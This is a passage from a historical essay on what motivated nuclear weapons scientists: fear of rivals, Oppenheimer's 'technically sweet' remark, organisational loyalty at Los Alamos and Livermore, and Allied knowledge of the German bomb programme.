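Fermi, Bethe and Wheeler all began work before there was a "technically sweet" design. Wheeler was on leave in Europe and "certainly didn't want to do it". The physicist Niels Bohr, with whom he was staying in Copenhagen, asked him at breakfast whether he imagined Europe would be free of Soviet control without the atomic bomb. Wheeler then left for Los Alamos, which is good evidence that fear of a rival could lead a physicist to join an unpromising project.

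Wheeler's own recruiting shows how easily the motives mixed. On 29 March 1951 he asked Feynman, his former student, to give up a planned year in Brazil. He put the chance of war by September at 40 per cent or more, and argued that the country's best physicists should not be improving fission bombs by a factor of two when they could be pursuing factors of five and twenty. The first argument appealed to fear and the second partly to professional ambition. Feynman declined, but his refusal is weak evidence about the appeal of the new design. Teller and Ulam's report was secret and less than three weeks old, so he may not have heard of it.

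The physicists' reaction to Hiroshima suggests that fear of a rival and interest in the design do not explain every change in their views. In June 1945 an advisory panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton recommended work on fusion weapons. In September the same four men advised against it. According to Compton's summary, they would prefer defeat in war to a victory won through the disaster such a weapon would cause. They still thought the bomb probably feasible, and no new technical result had discouraged them. Peace had removed the immediate need for a bigger weapon, but they had also seen what the first one did to a city.

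### Sweet for both sides

Another explanation for the change in 1951 is that a bomb feasible for one side is feasible for the other. Oppenheimer made this argument himself on 13 April. It explains how a moral objection could depend on a technical result, without requiring anyone to have been fascinated by the design.

Oppenheimer said that in 1949 the committee wanted to keep the hydrogen bomb out of Soviet hands. Its members thought the Soviet atomic effort was largely imitative, so they hoped the Soviets might not get far if the United States did not set the pace. They also thought that America, with its exposed cities, had more to lose than the Soviet Union if both had the weapon. He said that if they had had the technical knowledge he had by 1954, they would have seen that keeping it from the enemy was "almost hopeless" and would have recommended going ahead at full steam.

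Let *q* be the chance that the Soviets build the hydrogen bomb if the United States holds back. Let *A* be the harm if both countries have it, and *B* the greater harm if only the Soviets do. Assume that the Soviets will certainly build one if the United States does. The expected harm is then *A* if the United States builds the bomb and *q* × *B* if it holds back, so holding back is better only while *q* is less than *A* divided by *B*. If a Soviet monopoly would be twice as bad as both countries having the bomb, the threshold is one half. Someone who put *q* at a fifth in 1949 and at nine tenths in 1951 would reverse his advice without hating the weapon any less or caring about its elegance.

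Bethe gave the clearest account of such a reversal. On 19 April one of Oppenheimer's lawyers asked Bethe whether he would have felt differently about the hydrogen bomb in 1949 if Teller's discovery had already existed. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Bethe replied that the question was very difficult to answer, but that he might have. He had started work on fusion in the summer of 1950 mainly because he hoped to prove that a bomb was impossible, which he thought would have made the United States most secure. Once Teller's discovery made the bomb look possible, he felt that "we should have that first and as soon as possible".

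In the summer of 1950 Bethe and Teller were therefore trying to answer the same question while hoping for opposite answers. Someone who knew only that both men were calculating fusion reactions could not have told which of them wanted the bomb. They also could not have safely inferred that Bethe was enjoying himself, even though the problem was as hard and interesting for him as for Teller.

Bethe was Oppenheimer's friend and his testimony helped the defence, so it needs support from the time, and his statements from 1950 provide some. In February he told Bradbury that developing the weapon was morally wrong and bad for national security, but that he might change his mind if war broke out. On television that month he said the only reason to develop it was that the Russians might get it first and force a surrender. War broke out in June, and he agreed to consult. The bomb began to look feasible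 in 1951, and he joined the effort. He had said in advance what might change his mind, which makes his account more credible than if he had only explained himself afterwards.

Bethe's description of the discovery is hard to reconcile with the rest of his testimony, though. He called it a stroke of genius that nobody could plan. In a 1952 memorandum he had written that it came about through a series of accidents, and that the calculations of 1950 would have led nearly every scientist to give up. If so, he had little reason to expect the Soviets to find it soon. Teller, who thought the idea had grown naturally out of earlier work, had better reason to expect a Soviet version. Galison and Bernstein note the irony that Teller's opponents stressed his genius because it helped them deny that Oppenheimer had delayed the bomb. Bethe could reply that it would have been reckless to count on the Soviets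 missing the idea, and they did test a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

The attraction of a sweet design and the fear that a rival will find it are hard to separate, because the simpler and cheaper a solution is, the more a physicist will admire it and the more likely it is that someone else can use it. A cleaner test than the hydrogen bomb would be a design that was beautiful but far beyond the enemy's means, or an ugly one that the enemy could easily copy.

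### Confession, description or defence

People who quote the remark usually take it as a confession that Oppenheimer had known the hydrogen bomb was wrong and gave in when somebody showed him an elegant way to build it. He repeated the thought to Gray in stronger words, so it wasn't a slip. There is also some evidence that he was enthusiastic in 1951. Teller, whose testimony badly damaged him, acknowledged that Oppenheimer had "warmly supported this new approach" at the Princeton meeting in June.

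Oppenheimer's conduct does not fit very well with a confession that the problem itself was his motive. When work on the problem was stuck in 1950, he "seemed rather glad to learn of the difficulties", according to Ulam. Someone who longed to see the idea work would not have reacted that way. Afterwards he did not go back to building bombs. He told the hearing that he had telephoned Bradbury after Teller asked for new leadership at Los Alamos, but that Bradbury showed no sign of wanting him back and that he was content at Princeton.

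More important, in 1952 he sat on a State Department panel that tried to head off the first full-scale test. The panel argued that neither country could develop the bomb without testing, and that there might still be time for an agreement with the Soviets. By his own rule, Oppenheimer should have waited for the technical success before arguing, but he argued when the device was almost ready and he knew how sweet the design was.

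The remark works better as a description of scientists in general. Oppenheimer said "you", not "I", and called it his judgment "in these things". Bradbury told the same hearing that "a scientist wants to know". The remark is roughly right about wartime Los Alamos. Galison and Bernstein find that virtually no scientist challenged the development of the atomic bomb before Germany's defeat. Bethe testified that he and his colleagues began to think about the moral implications only when the bomb dropped on Japan. Curiosity was the reason for staying that Rotblat, who left, heard most often. But the rule had exceptions even in 1945. A month before the Trinity test, the Franck Report, written by scientists in Chicago, was already arguing about how to use the bomb.

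Physicists argued about the hydrogen bomb for years before anyone could make one, which seems at first to refute this view. But they argued most fiercely when the design was bad and much less once it was good, which is more or less what Oppenheimer told Gray. People have room to say that they don't want the result only while a programme looks unpromising. This may be true even of scientists who aren't gripped by an elegant idea, because feasibility also brings in generals, budgets and rivals.

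He may also have said it because it was safe. His accusers wanted to know why he had opposed a weapon that the President went on to order, and some of them suspected disloyalty. Lewis Strauss, who had drafted a complaint to Truman in 1951, thought that men who had first objected on moral grounds were now hiding behind technical ones. It suited Oppenheimer to say that he had doubted a bad programme and supported a good one, as any sensible physicist would. It also helped him that the good programme had depended on an invention nobody could have ordered, because that meant his opposition had delayed nothing. He admitted at the same hearing that he had previously lied to security officers about an approach from a friend in 1943.

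In a June 1954 statement reported by the Federation of American Scientists, the Council of the American Physical Society warned that an adviser who feared charges like those against Oppenheimer might give advice that was politically safe instead of technically valid. The same fear could affect how an adviser explained his past advice.

If Oppenheimer was trying to protect himself, however, he did it badly. The safest story was that the committee had thought the bomb would not work, and he rejected it without being asked. When the government's lawyer, Roger Robb, pressed him on whether the statement he had signed in 1949 opposed only a crash programme, Oppenheimer answered, in the exchange that Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed, "No. It opposed the program." He also told the security board that "the Russians would have had it", which was a much better defence than "technically sweet".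 The pressure of the hearing probably explains why he made so much of the difference between the two programmes, but not why he put it in such an unflattering way.

Galison and Bernstein write that the new bomb attracted some physicists for purely technical reasons, but they say only that Oppenheimer "perhaps" judged the idea sweet when he accepted that it had to be done. They suggest that Bethe's fear of a Soviet bomb may have been typical of many. They also distinguish several things people meant by saying that the bomb "had to be built". Teller often meant that science by its nature follows every line of inquiry, so somebody was bound to try. He also thought that scientists owed their elected government whatever they could develop, and that the government should decide what to do with it. Others meant that one of two hostile powers would certainly build the bomb, so theirs had better be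 first. Oppenheimer's famous sentence fits Teller's view of science, and his "almost hopeless" fits the argument about a rival. He gave both reasons on the same day and never said which had mattered more.

On balance, Oppenheimer's remark is good evidence that a workable design tends to end argument about whether to build it, but weak evidence that he dropped his own opposition because he loved the design. He gave another reason that would have been enough by itself, and he then acted in a way that the remark would not lead us to expect.

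### What he had said in 1945

Oppenheimer could not have invented the idea for the hearing, because he had said something similar more than eight years earlier, when nobody was accusing him of anything. On 2 November 1945, just after resigning as director, he spoke to the Association of Los Alamos Scientists. The laboratory republished the text in 2023 as Oppenheimer's *Farewell, Los Alamos*. He began the passage on motives by warning that what people say about their motives may not be adequate, and then went through what people had said:

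- The enemy might develop the weapon first, and the war might be very long or even impossible to win without it. These concerns "wore off a little" once it was clear that the war would be won anyway.
- Some people were curious, and some wanted adventure. He thought both were right to.
- Some had a political argument. Atomic weapons were possible in principle, so the world ought to know what they could do and deal with them, and people would be readiest to do so while the evils of war were fresh.
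- If anyone was to develop the weapons, the United States offered the best chance of a reasonable outcome.

Oppenheimer believed that all of these reasons were true, and thought he had given each of them himself at one time or another. But he said the real reason the scientists had done the job was that it was "an organic necessity", because no scientist could have stopped it. A scientist, he said, believes that it is good to find out how the world works and to give mankind the greatest possible power to control it.

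Readers often see Oppenheimer's "organic necessity" passage without the motives he listed before it. In 1983, for example, Los Alamos National Laboratory opened an anniversary issue of its magazine with the passage and left out the list. The full speech is much more mixed evidence for the view that the problem itself was the motive. Within six months of Germany's surrender, Oppenheimer described a rival threat that was real at first and then faded, which separates the motive for joining the project from the motive for staying.

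His "organic necessity" also differs from technical sweetness, the term he used in 1954 for the appeal of a solution so good that people could not argue with it. In 1945 he was describing a belief that knowledge and power are good for humanity, which a scientist could hold while working on a very dull project. The introduction to *Oppenheimer's Farewell Speech* on the website of the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes him as justifying the bomb as inevitable instead of apologising for it. That seems fair, and it is a reason for caution about the motive he gave. He was speaking to several hundred people who shared the work and the unease, and he told them that they had acted as true scientists must. By Mills's argument about audiences, this was the motive they would most readily accept.

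Oppenheimer himself gave another reason to doubt that belief in knowledge for its own sake kept the scientists at work. In the same speech, he said he did not feel that any of them had learned very much "in a deep sense" from the work. Two weeks later, in an address published as *Atomic Weapons* (Oppenheimer, 1946), he said that Los Alamos had produced many surprises but little fundamental discovery and no great new insight into the physical world. If the scientists were there because they believed it is good to find out how the world works, Los Alamos was poorly suited to that aim. Wanting to know whether the device would go off is a narrower kind of curiosity, closer to an engineer's than to Einstein's.

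### Wonder and its limits

The historian Mark Fiege makes the fullest case for the larger kind of curiosity in *The Atomic Scientists, the Sense of Wonder, and the Bomb*, which starts with a story about the evening before the Trinity test. Oppenheimer had climbed the steel tower to check the bomb and returned to base camp. While talking to the metallurgist Cyril Smith, he looked up at the darkening hills. "Funny," he said, "how the mountains always inspire our work."

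Fiege takes the comment seriously. Physicists studied the atom for several reasons, including ambition and prestige, but he thinks the strongest may have been wonder, by which he means curiosity together with awe and delight at what one finds. They seldom mentioned wonder in their papers, where it had no accepted place, so he looks for it in their memoirs, interviews and popular writing. In 1930 Einstein called "cosmic religious feeling" the strongest and noblest motive for research. Rabi was frightened as a boy by the moon rising at the end of a New York street, and later called physicists "the Peter Pans of the human race". Szilard thought he had become a scientist because in some ways he had remained a child.

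Most of these are recollections by famous men explaining their lives, and they deserve the same suspicion as any other memoir. Fiege also reports exceptions. Peierls, whose memorandum with Frisch did much to start the British project, liked machinery, railways and radios as a boy. Robert Serber, who wrote the primer on bomb physics for new arrivals at Los Alamos, had a practical bent and first took a degree in engineering. Perhaps enjoyment of making things work contributed as much to the bomb as curiosity about the cosmos.

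Fiege himself acknowledges that wonder was essential to the discoveries scientists needed to build the bomb, but it "did not compel them to transform their knowledge into a weapon". Wonder explains why some people understood fission in 1939, and why they had spent their youth on a subject with no obvious use. Explaining why they then went to Los Alamos requires another motive, such as fear of Germany, loyalty to a friend or the narrower wish to see a difficult device work.

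In peacetime, fascination with physics could even keep physicists away from weapons. The most exciting physics of the late 1940s was in the universities, where people were studying mesons, short-lived particles with no military use. In March 1950, Teller published an appeal for scientists to return to the weapons laboratories. He complained that they had been "on a honeymoon with mesons" and told them the holiday was over.

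## The view that colleagues, careers and organisation kept scientists working

Teller was appealing for staff. A physicist who feared Stalin or was fascinated by fusion could do very little about it without a laboratory. Fear also varies with the news, and curiosity fades when an interesting problem turns into months of checking, yet people keep coming to work. On the sociological view, they do so because an organisation pays them, gives them colleagues they like and equipment they couldn't get elsewhere, and makes it awkward to leave. The organisation can also sustain fear and curiosity, since managers can remind staff of the enemy and give them a new problem when they have solved the last one.

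### How Oppenheimer became a leader

In *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?*, Thorpe and Shapin (2000) ask why so many physicists credited the success of a huge organisation to one man's personality. The physicists themselves called what he had charisma. The sociologist Max Weber had used the word for authority that rests on a person's apparently extraordinary gifts instead of an office or a set of rules, and he thought modern bureaucracy was driving it out. Thorpe and Shapin argue that it flourished at Los Alamos because nobody was sure what sort of place the laboratory was. An Army base, a university department and an engineering works have different rules about who gives orders and who may talk to whom, and people needed somebody to vouch for one set of rules. On this account, Oppenheimer acquired his charisma at Los Alamos, with his colleagues' help.

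Oppenheimer had shown little talent for management before. One friend said he couldn't run a hamburger stand. When the Chicago physicist Samuel Allison looked at his plan for a laboratory of a hundred people and asked where the shipping clerks were, Oppenheimer replied that the laboratory wasn't going to ship anything. He also wanted the Army to run the laboratory and commission its senior scientists. He took the physical examination himself and began to enrol as a lieutenant colonel.

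Rabi and another physicist, Robert Bacher, were horrified by the plan for a military laboratory and argued that people would not feel free to criticise anyone who outranked them. Rabi warned that none of them would come. Oppenheimer wrote to James Conant, one of the civilians in charge of the project, that "the solidarity of physicists is such" that many others would back out too. Groves and Conant gave way, and the laboratory became a civilian one under the University of California. Bacher still included his resignation in his letter of acceptance, effective the day the Army took over.

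This quarrel is better evidence about motive than anything the physicists later said about charisma. In early 1943 they believed they were in a race with Germany, yet they threatened to stay away because they disliked the proposed organisation. Edward Condon, the associate director, did leave that April and gave the security rules as a reason. For him, at least, the German threat did not outweigh bad working conditions. Rabi's motive is less clear. He also said that a laboratory run by rank wouldn't work, and someone terrified of a German bomb would have had good reason to object to an organisation he expected to fail.

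The physicists now needed Oppenheimer to defend the arrangement, and he learned to do it well. When a security officer complained that a young soldier had sat on the edge of his desk, Oppenheimer answered that in this laboratory anybody could sit on anybody else's desk. He left most of the bullying to others. William Parsons, the naval officer who ran ordnance, wanted "ruthless, brutal people" to enforce schedules, and in March 1945 a "Cowpuncher Committee" under Allison began driving the final work on the plutonium bomb. Thorpe and Shapin find that the scientists blamed other people for this pressure and credited Oppenheimer with the fellowship.

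Much of that fellowship centred on the Colloquium, a weekly meeting where staff heard about work in other parts of the laboratory. Bethe proposed it in May 1943. Groves was uneasy about it from the start, but he came to agree that it served less to spread information than to maintain "morale and a feeling of common purpose and responsibility". The theorist Victor Weisskopf said that a similar council made you feel you knew what was going on, and that the feeling mattered even if it was an illusion.

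The openness had limits. As a compromise with Groves, the Colloquium admitted only people with a scientific degree. This kept out most of the enlisted technicians, who made up about half of the laboratory's 2,200 workers by May 1945. In The Harvard Gazette's *Closer look at ‘father of atomic bomb’* (2023), Shapin said that many of the physicists were comfortable with secrecy in a project of such importance.

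### Why it was hard to leave

Scientists often came to Los Alamos with people they already knew. Christy followed his former teacher, and the physicist Robert Wilson brought his team from Princeton, including Feynman. Because these colleagues decided together whether to join, anyone who later wanted to leave had to leave friends behind.

A physicist who resigned lost his house and his neighbours along with his job. The Army ran the shops, the mess halls and a cinema that doubled as a church on Sundays. The scientists were young, with an average age of 29 by one calculation and 24 by another, and they gave parties and cleared their own ski run. Because of the secrecy rules, a physicist who left also lost the only people with whom he could discuss the work he had been doing.

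Deadlines made leaving harder still. Thorpe and Shapin note that scientists who were used to little money and plenty of time now had plenty of money and little time. On that kind of schedule, a test or delivery is always a few weeks away and somebody else's work depends on yours, so there is never a good time to resign.

The work was divided among small groups. Groups and sections usually had five to ten members, and by July 1945 the explosives division had sixteen groups, many with their own sections. A chemist there could spend his days casting explosive charges and leave the purpose of the bomb to someone else. Compartmentalization, the rule that staff learn only what their own task requires, narrowed people's focus further. Groves called it the heart of security, but he also liked it because it made people "stick to their knitting". He said it showed everyone that the project existed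 to make a specific product, not to let individuals satisfy their curiosity.

Groves evidently thought curiosity distracted from the work, but many scientists thought compartmentalization was the real obstacle. Szilard complained in 1942 that it strained relations between old friends such as himself and Teller, and led them to misunderstand each other's physics. Compartmentalization also only partly explains why people kept working. The workers at Oak Ridge couldn't object to what they were making because they didn't know what it was, but they couldn't be inspired by it either, so they must have had some other reason to work. The physicists at Los Alamos knew what they were making, so ignorance can't explain why they stayed.

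Scientists might have kept working because they had a narrow idea of their own responsibility, which left goals to others and so gave them no professional grounds for refusing one. Thorpe's sociological biography *Oppenheimer* (2006) connects this idea with Weber's 1918 lecture on science as a vocation. Weber held that science can establish facts but cannot settle what people should value, and that scientists should therefore keep questions about ends out of their professional work. He wanted to protect science from politics. Thorpe takes up the philosopher Herbert Marcuse's objection that this kind of neutrality left scientists at the service of any power that chose to use them.

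Thorpe argues that Oppenheimer held an ethic close to Weber's and that specialised institutions encourage it. The board that judged Oppenheimer in 1954 insisted on this ethic. Thorpe says the board found that scientists overstep their authority when they concern themselves ethically with the consequences of their work, because elected representatives should decide such questions. Teller had argued much the same about the hydrogen bomb.

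The historian Silvan Schweber puts more of the blame on Oppenheimer's character and presents Bethe as a scientist who lived up to his responsibilities. But Bethe himself said he put off the moral question until Hiroshima, so Thorpe is probably right that the trouble was not just Oppenheimer's weakness. Still, a narrow sense of responsibility only removes a reason to stop, so scientists must have some other reason to work.

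Concern for their careers was part of what kept scientists working. Rotblat later reported that fear for their careers had kept some of his colleagues quiet, and leaving became harder in the permanent laboratories of the Cold War. Debra Rosenthal interviewed staff at Los Alamos and at Sandia, another weapons laboratory in New Mexico, for a book published in 1990. The Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, reprints several passages from it in *Working with Secrets*. "The longer you stay in weapons work, the harder it is to leave," one employee said. Another's doctoral adviser had warned him that he would be lost to civilisation for ever. Some academic scientists refused to send laboratory staff drafts of papers, and staff could not list classified projects on a public résumé.

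### Becoming a weapons designer at Livermore

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied how people came to accept this bargain. In the early 1980s, while campaigning in San Francisco for a freeze on nuclear weapons, he went to a high school to debate Tom Ramos, a weapons designer from the Livermore laboratory. He told Dreifus (2002), in *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, that he was shocked to find he liked Ramos. He moved to Livermore in 1987 to find out what such people were like, according to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* (1996).

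Gusterson had no security clearance and could get no further into the laboratory than the cafeteria. In his talk *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, he described how he met its scientists anyway. One weapons scientist spent three hours telling him his life story and then gave him the names of five colleagues, who passed him on to others. Gusterson shared three houses with laboratory staff over about two years, went to church most Sundays, joined the baseball and basketball teams and ran up a large bar tab. His book on the laboratory, *Nuclear Rites*, appeared in 1996. A later talk drew on more than 100 taped interviews with weapons scientists, according to MIT News' *Nuclear weapons scientists' histories probed* (2002).

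Gusterson found interviewees through a chain of personal recommendations, which tends to miss people who are isolated, unhappy or have already left. In *Nuclear Rites*, a review of his book, Yee (1998) also points out that secrecy forced Gusterson to rely on interviews instead of watching people work. His interviews are therefore better evidence of how designers talked about their lives than of what they said to each other at the office.

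More of the weapons designers Gusterson met were liberals than conservatives, though he had expected right-wing Republicans, and some had marched against the Vietnam War. When he asked why they had taken the job, they talked about the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork, the lasers and the supercomputers, and seldom mentioned politics. Many did not want a university career, with its grant proposals and fights for tenure, or a job in industry, where they would have less freedom to choose their research. One former protester had finished graduate school when there was little work for physicists. A professor who had trained several recruits said that his kinder, gentler students went into weapons work and the cut-throat ones became professors.

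One of the exceptions was the man who had told Gusterson his life story. He had escaped from North Korea when he was young, and he joined because he wanted to help fight communism.

Most of the others had to learn to think of themselves as weapons scientists. The investigation for a security clearance set newcomers apart as a trusted elite, and keeping secrets every day encouraged loyalty to the group. One wife learned what her husband was working on only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson. New designers then served as apprentices until they got a nuclear test of their own. They competed to have their ideas chosen and prepared for as long as eighteen months. Towards the end they worked seventy or eighty hours a week, and some slept on cots in their offices. After the test they felt let down, as people do after finishing a dissertation.

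Gusterson thinks the tests also taught designers to trust the weapons. Designers felt in control when they predicted what a bomb would do and then watched it happen. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), a review of his book, explains that this sense of control carried over to deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. Designers could not learn from a successful explosion in Nevada how two governments would behave in a crisis, although the sense of control would understandably be reassuring.

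Staff did think about the ethics of their work, but mostly alone. When Gusterson asked them about it, everyone told him he was lucky to be talking to them, because they thought about these things and their colleagues didn't. Each took the others' silence for indifference, and the laboratory provided no setting in which they could have learned otherwise, so anyone who had doubts would have supposed he was the only one. In a passage from *Nuclear Rites* that LASG also reprints, Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement, said that most employees had never given the morality of their work much thought. He too may have mistaken his colleagues' silence for indifference.

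Perhaps the most striking evidence of the influence of colleagues is that Gusterson, who arrived at the laboratory with nightmares about nuclear war, stopped having them after spending time among people who were at ease with the bomb. He drew no salary from the laboratory, had no clearance and designed nothing, so neither career nor curiosity about warheads could have caused the change. This is only one man's account of himself, but he had been an opponent of the bomb and had no job there to defend.

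### The X-ray laser

Ramos, his opponent in that first debate, began his Livermore career on the X-ray laser, which was meant to use a nuclear explosion to power X-ray beams that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight. It became part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme that President Reagan announced in 1983. Ramos later wrote a history of the laboratory. In *Thomas Ramos*, an interview with Zierler (2021), he gave fear of a Soviet hydrogen bomb as a major reason for its founding in 1952. He also described a rival closer to home, Los Alamos. A Livermore designer could spend a whole career without meeting a Soviet counterpart, but was always competing with Los Alamos. While working in the archives, Ramos found a top-secret Los Alamos document from the 1960s on which somebody had written that no Livermore physicist was to see it under any circumstances.

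In *Star Warriors* (1985), the journalist William Broad described the young physicists working on the X-ray laser. They belonged to a group led by Lowell Wood, a protégé of Teller's, and worked very long hours. MIT Technology Review's reviewer, who had written his own study of nuclear workers, found in Broad's book the same silence about politics and passion for technical work that Gusterson described.

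Peter Hagelstein, the best known of the group, had come from MIT as a student with no wish to work on weapons. He wanted to build an X-ray laser for ordinary laboratories, where it might help biologists see very small structures, and hoped it would win him a Nobel Prize. Livermore had the computers he needed. But his calculations also applied to a laser powered by a bomb, and in 1979 he suggested a way to make one. He told Broad that he had once thought there was something evil about weapons but had come to see them as an interesting physics problem. His girlfriend, who opposed the work, joined protests against the laboratory.

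Hagelstein fits the fascination view up to a point. The problem attracted him to Livermore, but it does not explain why he worked on its military version. The weapons programme had the money, and the people he saw every day were working on weapons. In 1986 he left for a post at MIT, while the Soviet Union was still the enemy and missile defence was well funded. He evidently did not need the laboratory once he could do physics somewhere else. Someone with ten years of secret work and nothing to show another employer would have found it much harder to leave.

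### After the Soviet collapse

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and the United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. Within a year, Livermore's designers had lost both their enemy and the part of their work they cared about most. They told Gusterson that they felt thrown away, and one put a sign on his office door that read "Will work for food". If fear of the Soviets had kept them there, we would expect them to have felt some relief.

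Money calmed them. In a 2008 interview with the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott, Gusterson described a bargain between the laboratories and the Clinton administration. The laboratories would find other ways to maintain the weapons and train new designers if the government gave them more money not to test than it had given them to test. The government paid for supercomputers, a machine that X-rays the core of a simulated warhead and, at Livermore, the most powerful laser in the world. In a later talk, Gusterson said that spending on weapons research rose above its Cold War average, even after inflation, and that the laboratories kept roughly as many weapons scientists as before.

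This is the best evidence for the organisational view. The threat shrank and the most exciting work stopped, but the money and the laboratories continued. The evidence is imperfect because a steady headcount doesn't mean the same people stayed, and the new machines posed interesting problems of their own. Older designers insisted nothing could replace a real nuclear test, and some staff went camping at the Nevada test site on weekends. Russia also still had about 12,000 nuclear weapons, so the threat had not disappeared.

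The official reasons for the work changed more than the work did. The abstract of *Testing times*, Gusterson's doctoral dissertation, describes scientists and managers adapting Cold War ideas to justify continuing their work after the Cold War ended. They now had an ageing stockpile to look after. Ramos moved into work against the spread of nuclear weapons. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, Gusterson reports that senior managers told him the reliability of the stockpile ultimately rested on the judgment of the weapons scientists. That may well be true, but it also makes keeping the staff a purpose of the laboratory. The two laboratories later competed to design a more reliable warhead, a project that Congress cancelled. Gusterson said one aim was to give younger designers something to learn on.

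The American designers also met the Russians they had been deterring. In *Re-Imagining Russian Nuclear Weapons Scientists*, Gusterson describes a Livermore physicist who found "tremendous camaraderie" with his Russian counterpart and compared it to working with his brother. A Los Alamos scientist banged the table and exclaimed, "they're just like us!" Some of the Russians had at one point gone three months without pay and were growing their own vegetables. They were still weapons scientists, so salary can't have been their only reason for staying, although few of them can have had better jobs to go to.

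### Fond memories and sincere beliefs

Nearly all the testimony about fellowship at Los Alamos dates from after the project had succeeded, which is an obvious weakness. Bethe called Los Alamos the great time of its scientists' lives, and others called it a golden time or compared it to Plato's republic. Security rules forbade personal journals. One of the earliest descriptions of Oppenheimer's manner is a letter that an enlisted man wrote to his parents the day after Hiroshima, and some of the praise comes from friends who were defending him around the time of the 1954 hearing. Thorpe and Shapin admit all this, but they accept the stories as a fair guide to wartime feeling because so many different people told similar ones.

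People who had enjoyed themselves were probably more willing to reminisce. Rabi, who was one of them, wrote to Weisskopf more than twenty years later that their exaltation "was not shared by everybody" and that people forgot the extreme tension at Los Alamos. Seth Neddermeyer, who pioneered the method used in the plutonium bomb, thought Oppenheimer was an intellectual snob.

Even where the fellowship was real, it did not always make people stay. Many of those who said they had never had so much fun went back to their universities with relief once the war was over. Wilson said he became more intelligent in Oppenheimer's presence, yet he called a meeting in 1945 to ask whether the work should go on. A defender of the organisational view can answer that in 1945 a physicist's career lay in the universities and his friends were going back too. That is reasonable, but an explanation that covers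 both staying at Livermore and leaving Los Alamos risks fitting any outcome. The view is more convincing when its defenders can say in advance what would make people stay, as they can with the money after 1992.

The designers' belief in deterrence is a more serious objection to the view that careers and colleagues explain everything. When Gusterson asked whether their weapons would ever be used, they said of course not, and they had no nightmares about them. One was proud of having saved millions of lives by preventing a third world war. Some would have refused to work on napalm or land mines, which kill people, but thought nuclear weapons more ethical because they prevented wars. McMaster University's *Writing Problems* retells the story of a designer Gusterson calls Sylvia, whose aunt suffered radiation sickness after the bombing of Hiroshima. Sylvia felt that she was protecting children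 and the country.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton has called this confidence a form of denial. Even if he is right, the designers could have been sincere, and their belief may have been more than a later justification. Sylvia and her colleagues may have become surer of deterrence after they arrived, with help from the people around them, and that belief could still have been part of what kept them there. If so, the organisation kept them working partly by strengthening their belief in deterrence.

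Belief in deterrence also differs from Szilard's fear of a German bomb, which had to end when Germany surrendered. A designer who believes that nuclear weapons keep the peace has a reason to maintain them as long as any other country has some, whoever is ahead. The designer would still have that reason after the Soviet collapse, though it might be weaker.

Some people left anyway. MIT Technology Review describes three scientists in *Nuclear Rites* who had watched bombs explode above ground. One found it spectacular. Another felt a heaviness that turned into lasting misgivings. The third crouched in terror, his heart pounding, and wet himself. He eventually gave up weapons work, although he could talk about bombs as technically as anyone. The United States moved its tests underground in 1963, and designers who joined after that watched needles flicker in a control room instead.

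## What happened at Los Alamos when the German threat faded

Unlike Livermore's designers, who lost their enemy after forty years of building bombs, the scientists at Los Alamos lost theirs before they had finished the first one. This makes Los Alamos the best-known case for the threat-removal test. But the test depends on scientists learning that the threat has gone, and it is hard to say when anyone at Los Alamos learned this.

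### What the Allies knew

According to Wellerstein, the Allies gradually became more confident that Germany had no serious bomb programme. The British reached this conclusion first because they had better spies in Germany than the Americans, among them Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist who worked for the scientific publisher Springer. By the end of 1943 they had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. They could account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's most famous nuclear physicist, much too easily, and they saw no sign of industrial work on the scale a bomb would need.

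The British passed this on to the Manhattan Project, and in January 1944 Groves declined to accept it as final. In February Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few members of Congress that the country was "probably in a race with the enemy". In June he told some of the same men that the country "had been in a serious race" and that the Germans had probably been ahead at the beginning. Wellerstein points out the change of tense. By June, Stimson was using the German threat to justify what the project had already done. Bush, who was at the June meeting, thought the Americans were probably well ahead by then because the Allies had been bombing German industry so heavily.

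Direct evidence came that autumn from Alsos, a mission of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe to seize German laboratories, papers and physicists. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read captured documents, inspected laboratories, questioned scientists and had river water checked for radioactivity. In late November 1944 he concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time, though even he wanted more confirmation. Wellerstein thinks Groves was not entirely convinced until Alsos had seized the remaining German material and scientists in the spring of 1945. Groves's biographer Stan Norris, in a comment beneath Wellerstein's *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (2012), dates Groves's change of mind earlier, to around the beginning of December 1944.

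The German threat took about a year and a half to disappear, even for the people with the best information, so a physicist who was at Los Alamos only because of Germany would have had no obvious day to resign.

### Who at Los Alamos could have known

Most of the scientists did not have the best information. Norris says it is unclear how soon and how widely they heard what Alsos had found, and that Groves tried to restrict the news to keep them working. If so, Groves must have thought some of them might stop if they knew. He may have misjudged them, but he had considerable experience managing them. His caution is some evidence that fear of Germany still mattered at the laboratory in late 1944.

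A few people were better informed. James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron and head of the British mission, received high-level intelligence and sometimes shared it with Rotblat. Rotblat described one such occasion in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, which the historian Martin Sherwin recorded in 1989. The Germans were putting up strange structures on the coasts of Normandy and Belgium, and British intelligence suspected that they meant to fire radioactive material at London. Rotblat calculated that the Germans could not make enough of it. Sherwin recalled that Philip Morrison, another physicist on the project, had kept trying until quite late to work out whether the Germans were moving supplies for a bomb.

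Wilson, who led one of the laboratory's research divisions, had no such source. When an interviewer suggested that the Germans' lack of progress must soon have become clear, he answered that he and his colleagues understood this at the end of the war.

The scientists at Los Alamos could have worked out for themselves that Germany was unlikely to build a bomb, as Rotblat did. When he arrived in early 1944, he was struck by how much money, labour and equipment the Americans needed, even though nobody was bombing them and they were still far from a weapon. He thought it very unlikely that Germany could do the same while losing the war. Compton had also used the American project to judge the German one in 1942, but he based his judgment on what was possible, while Rotblat based his on what he saw building a bomb involved.

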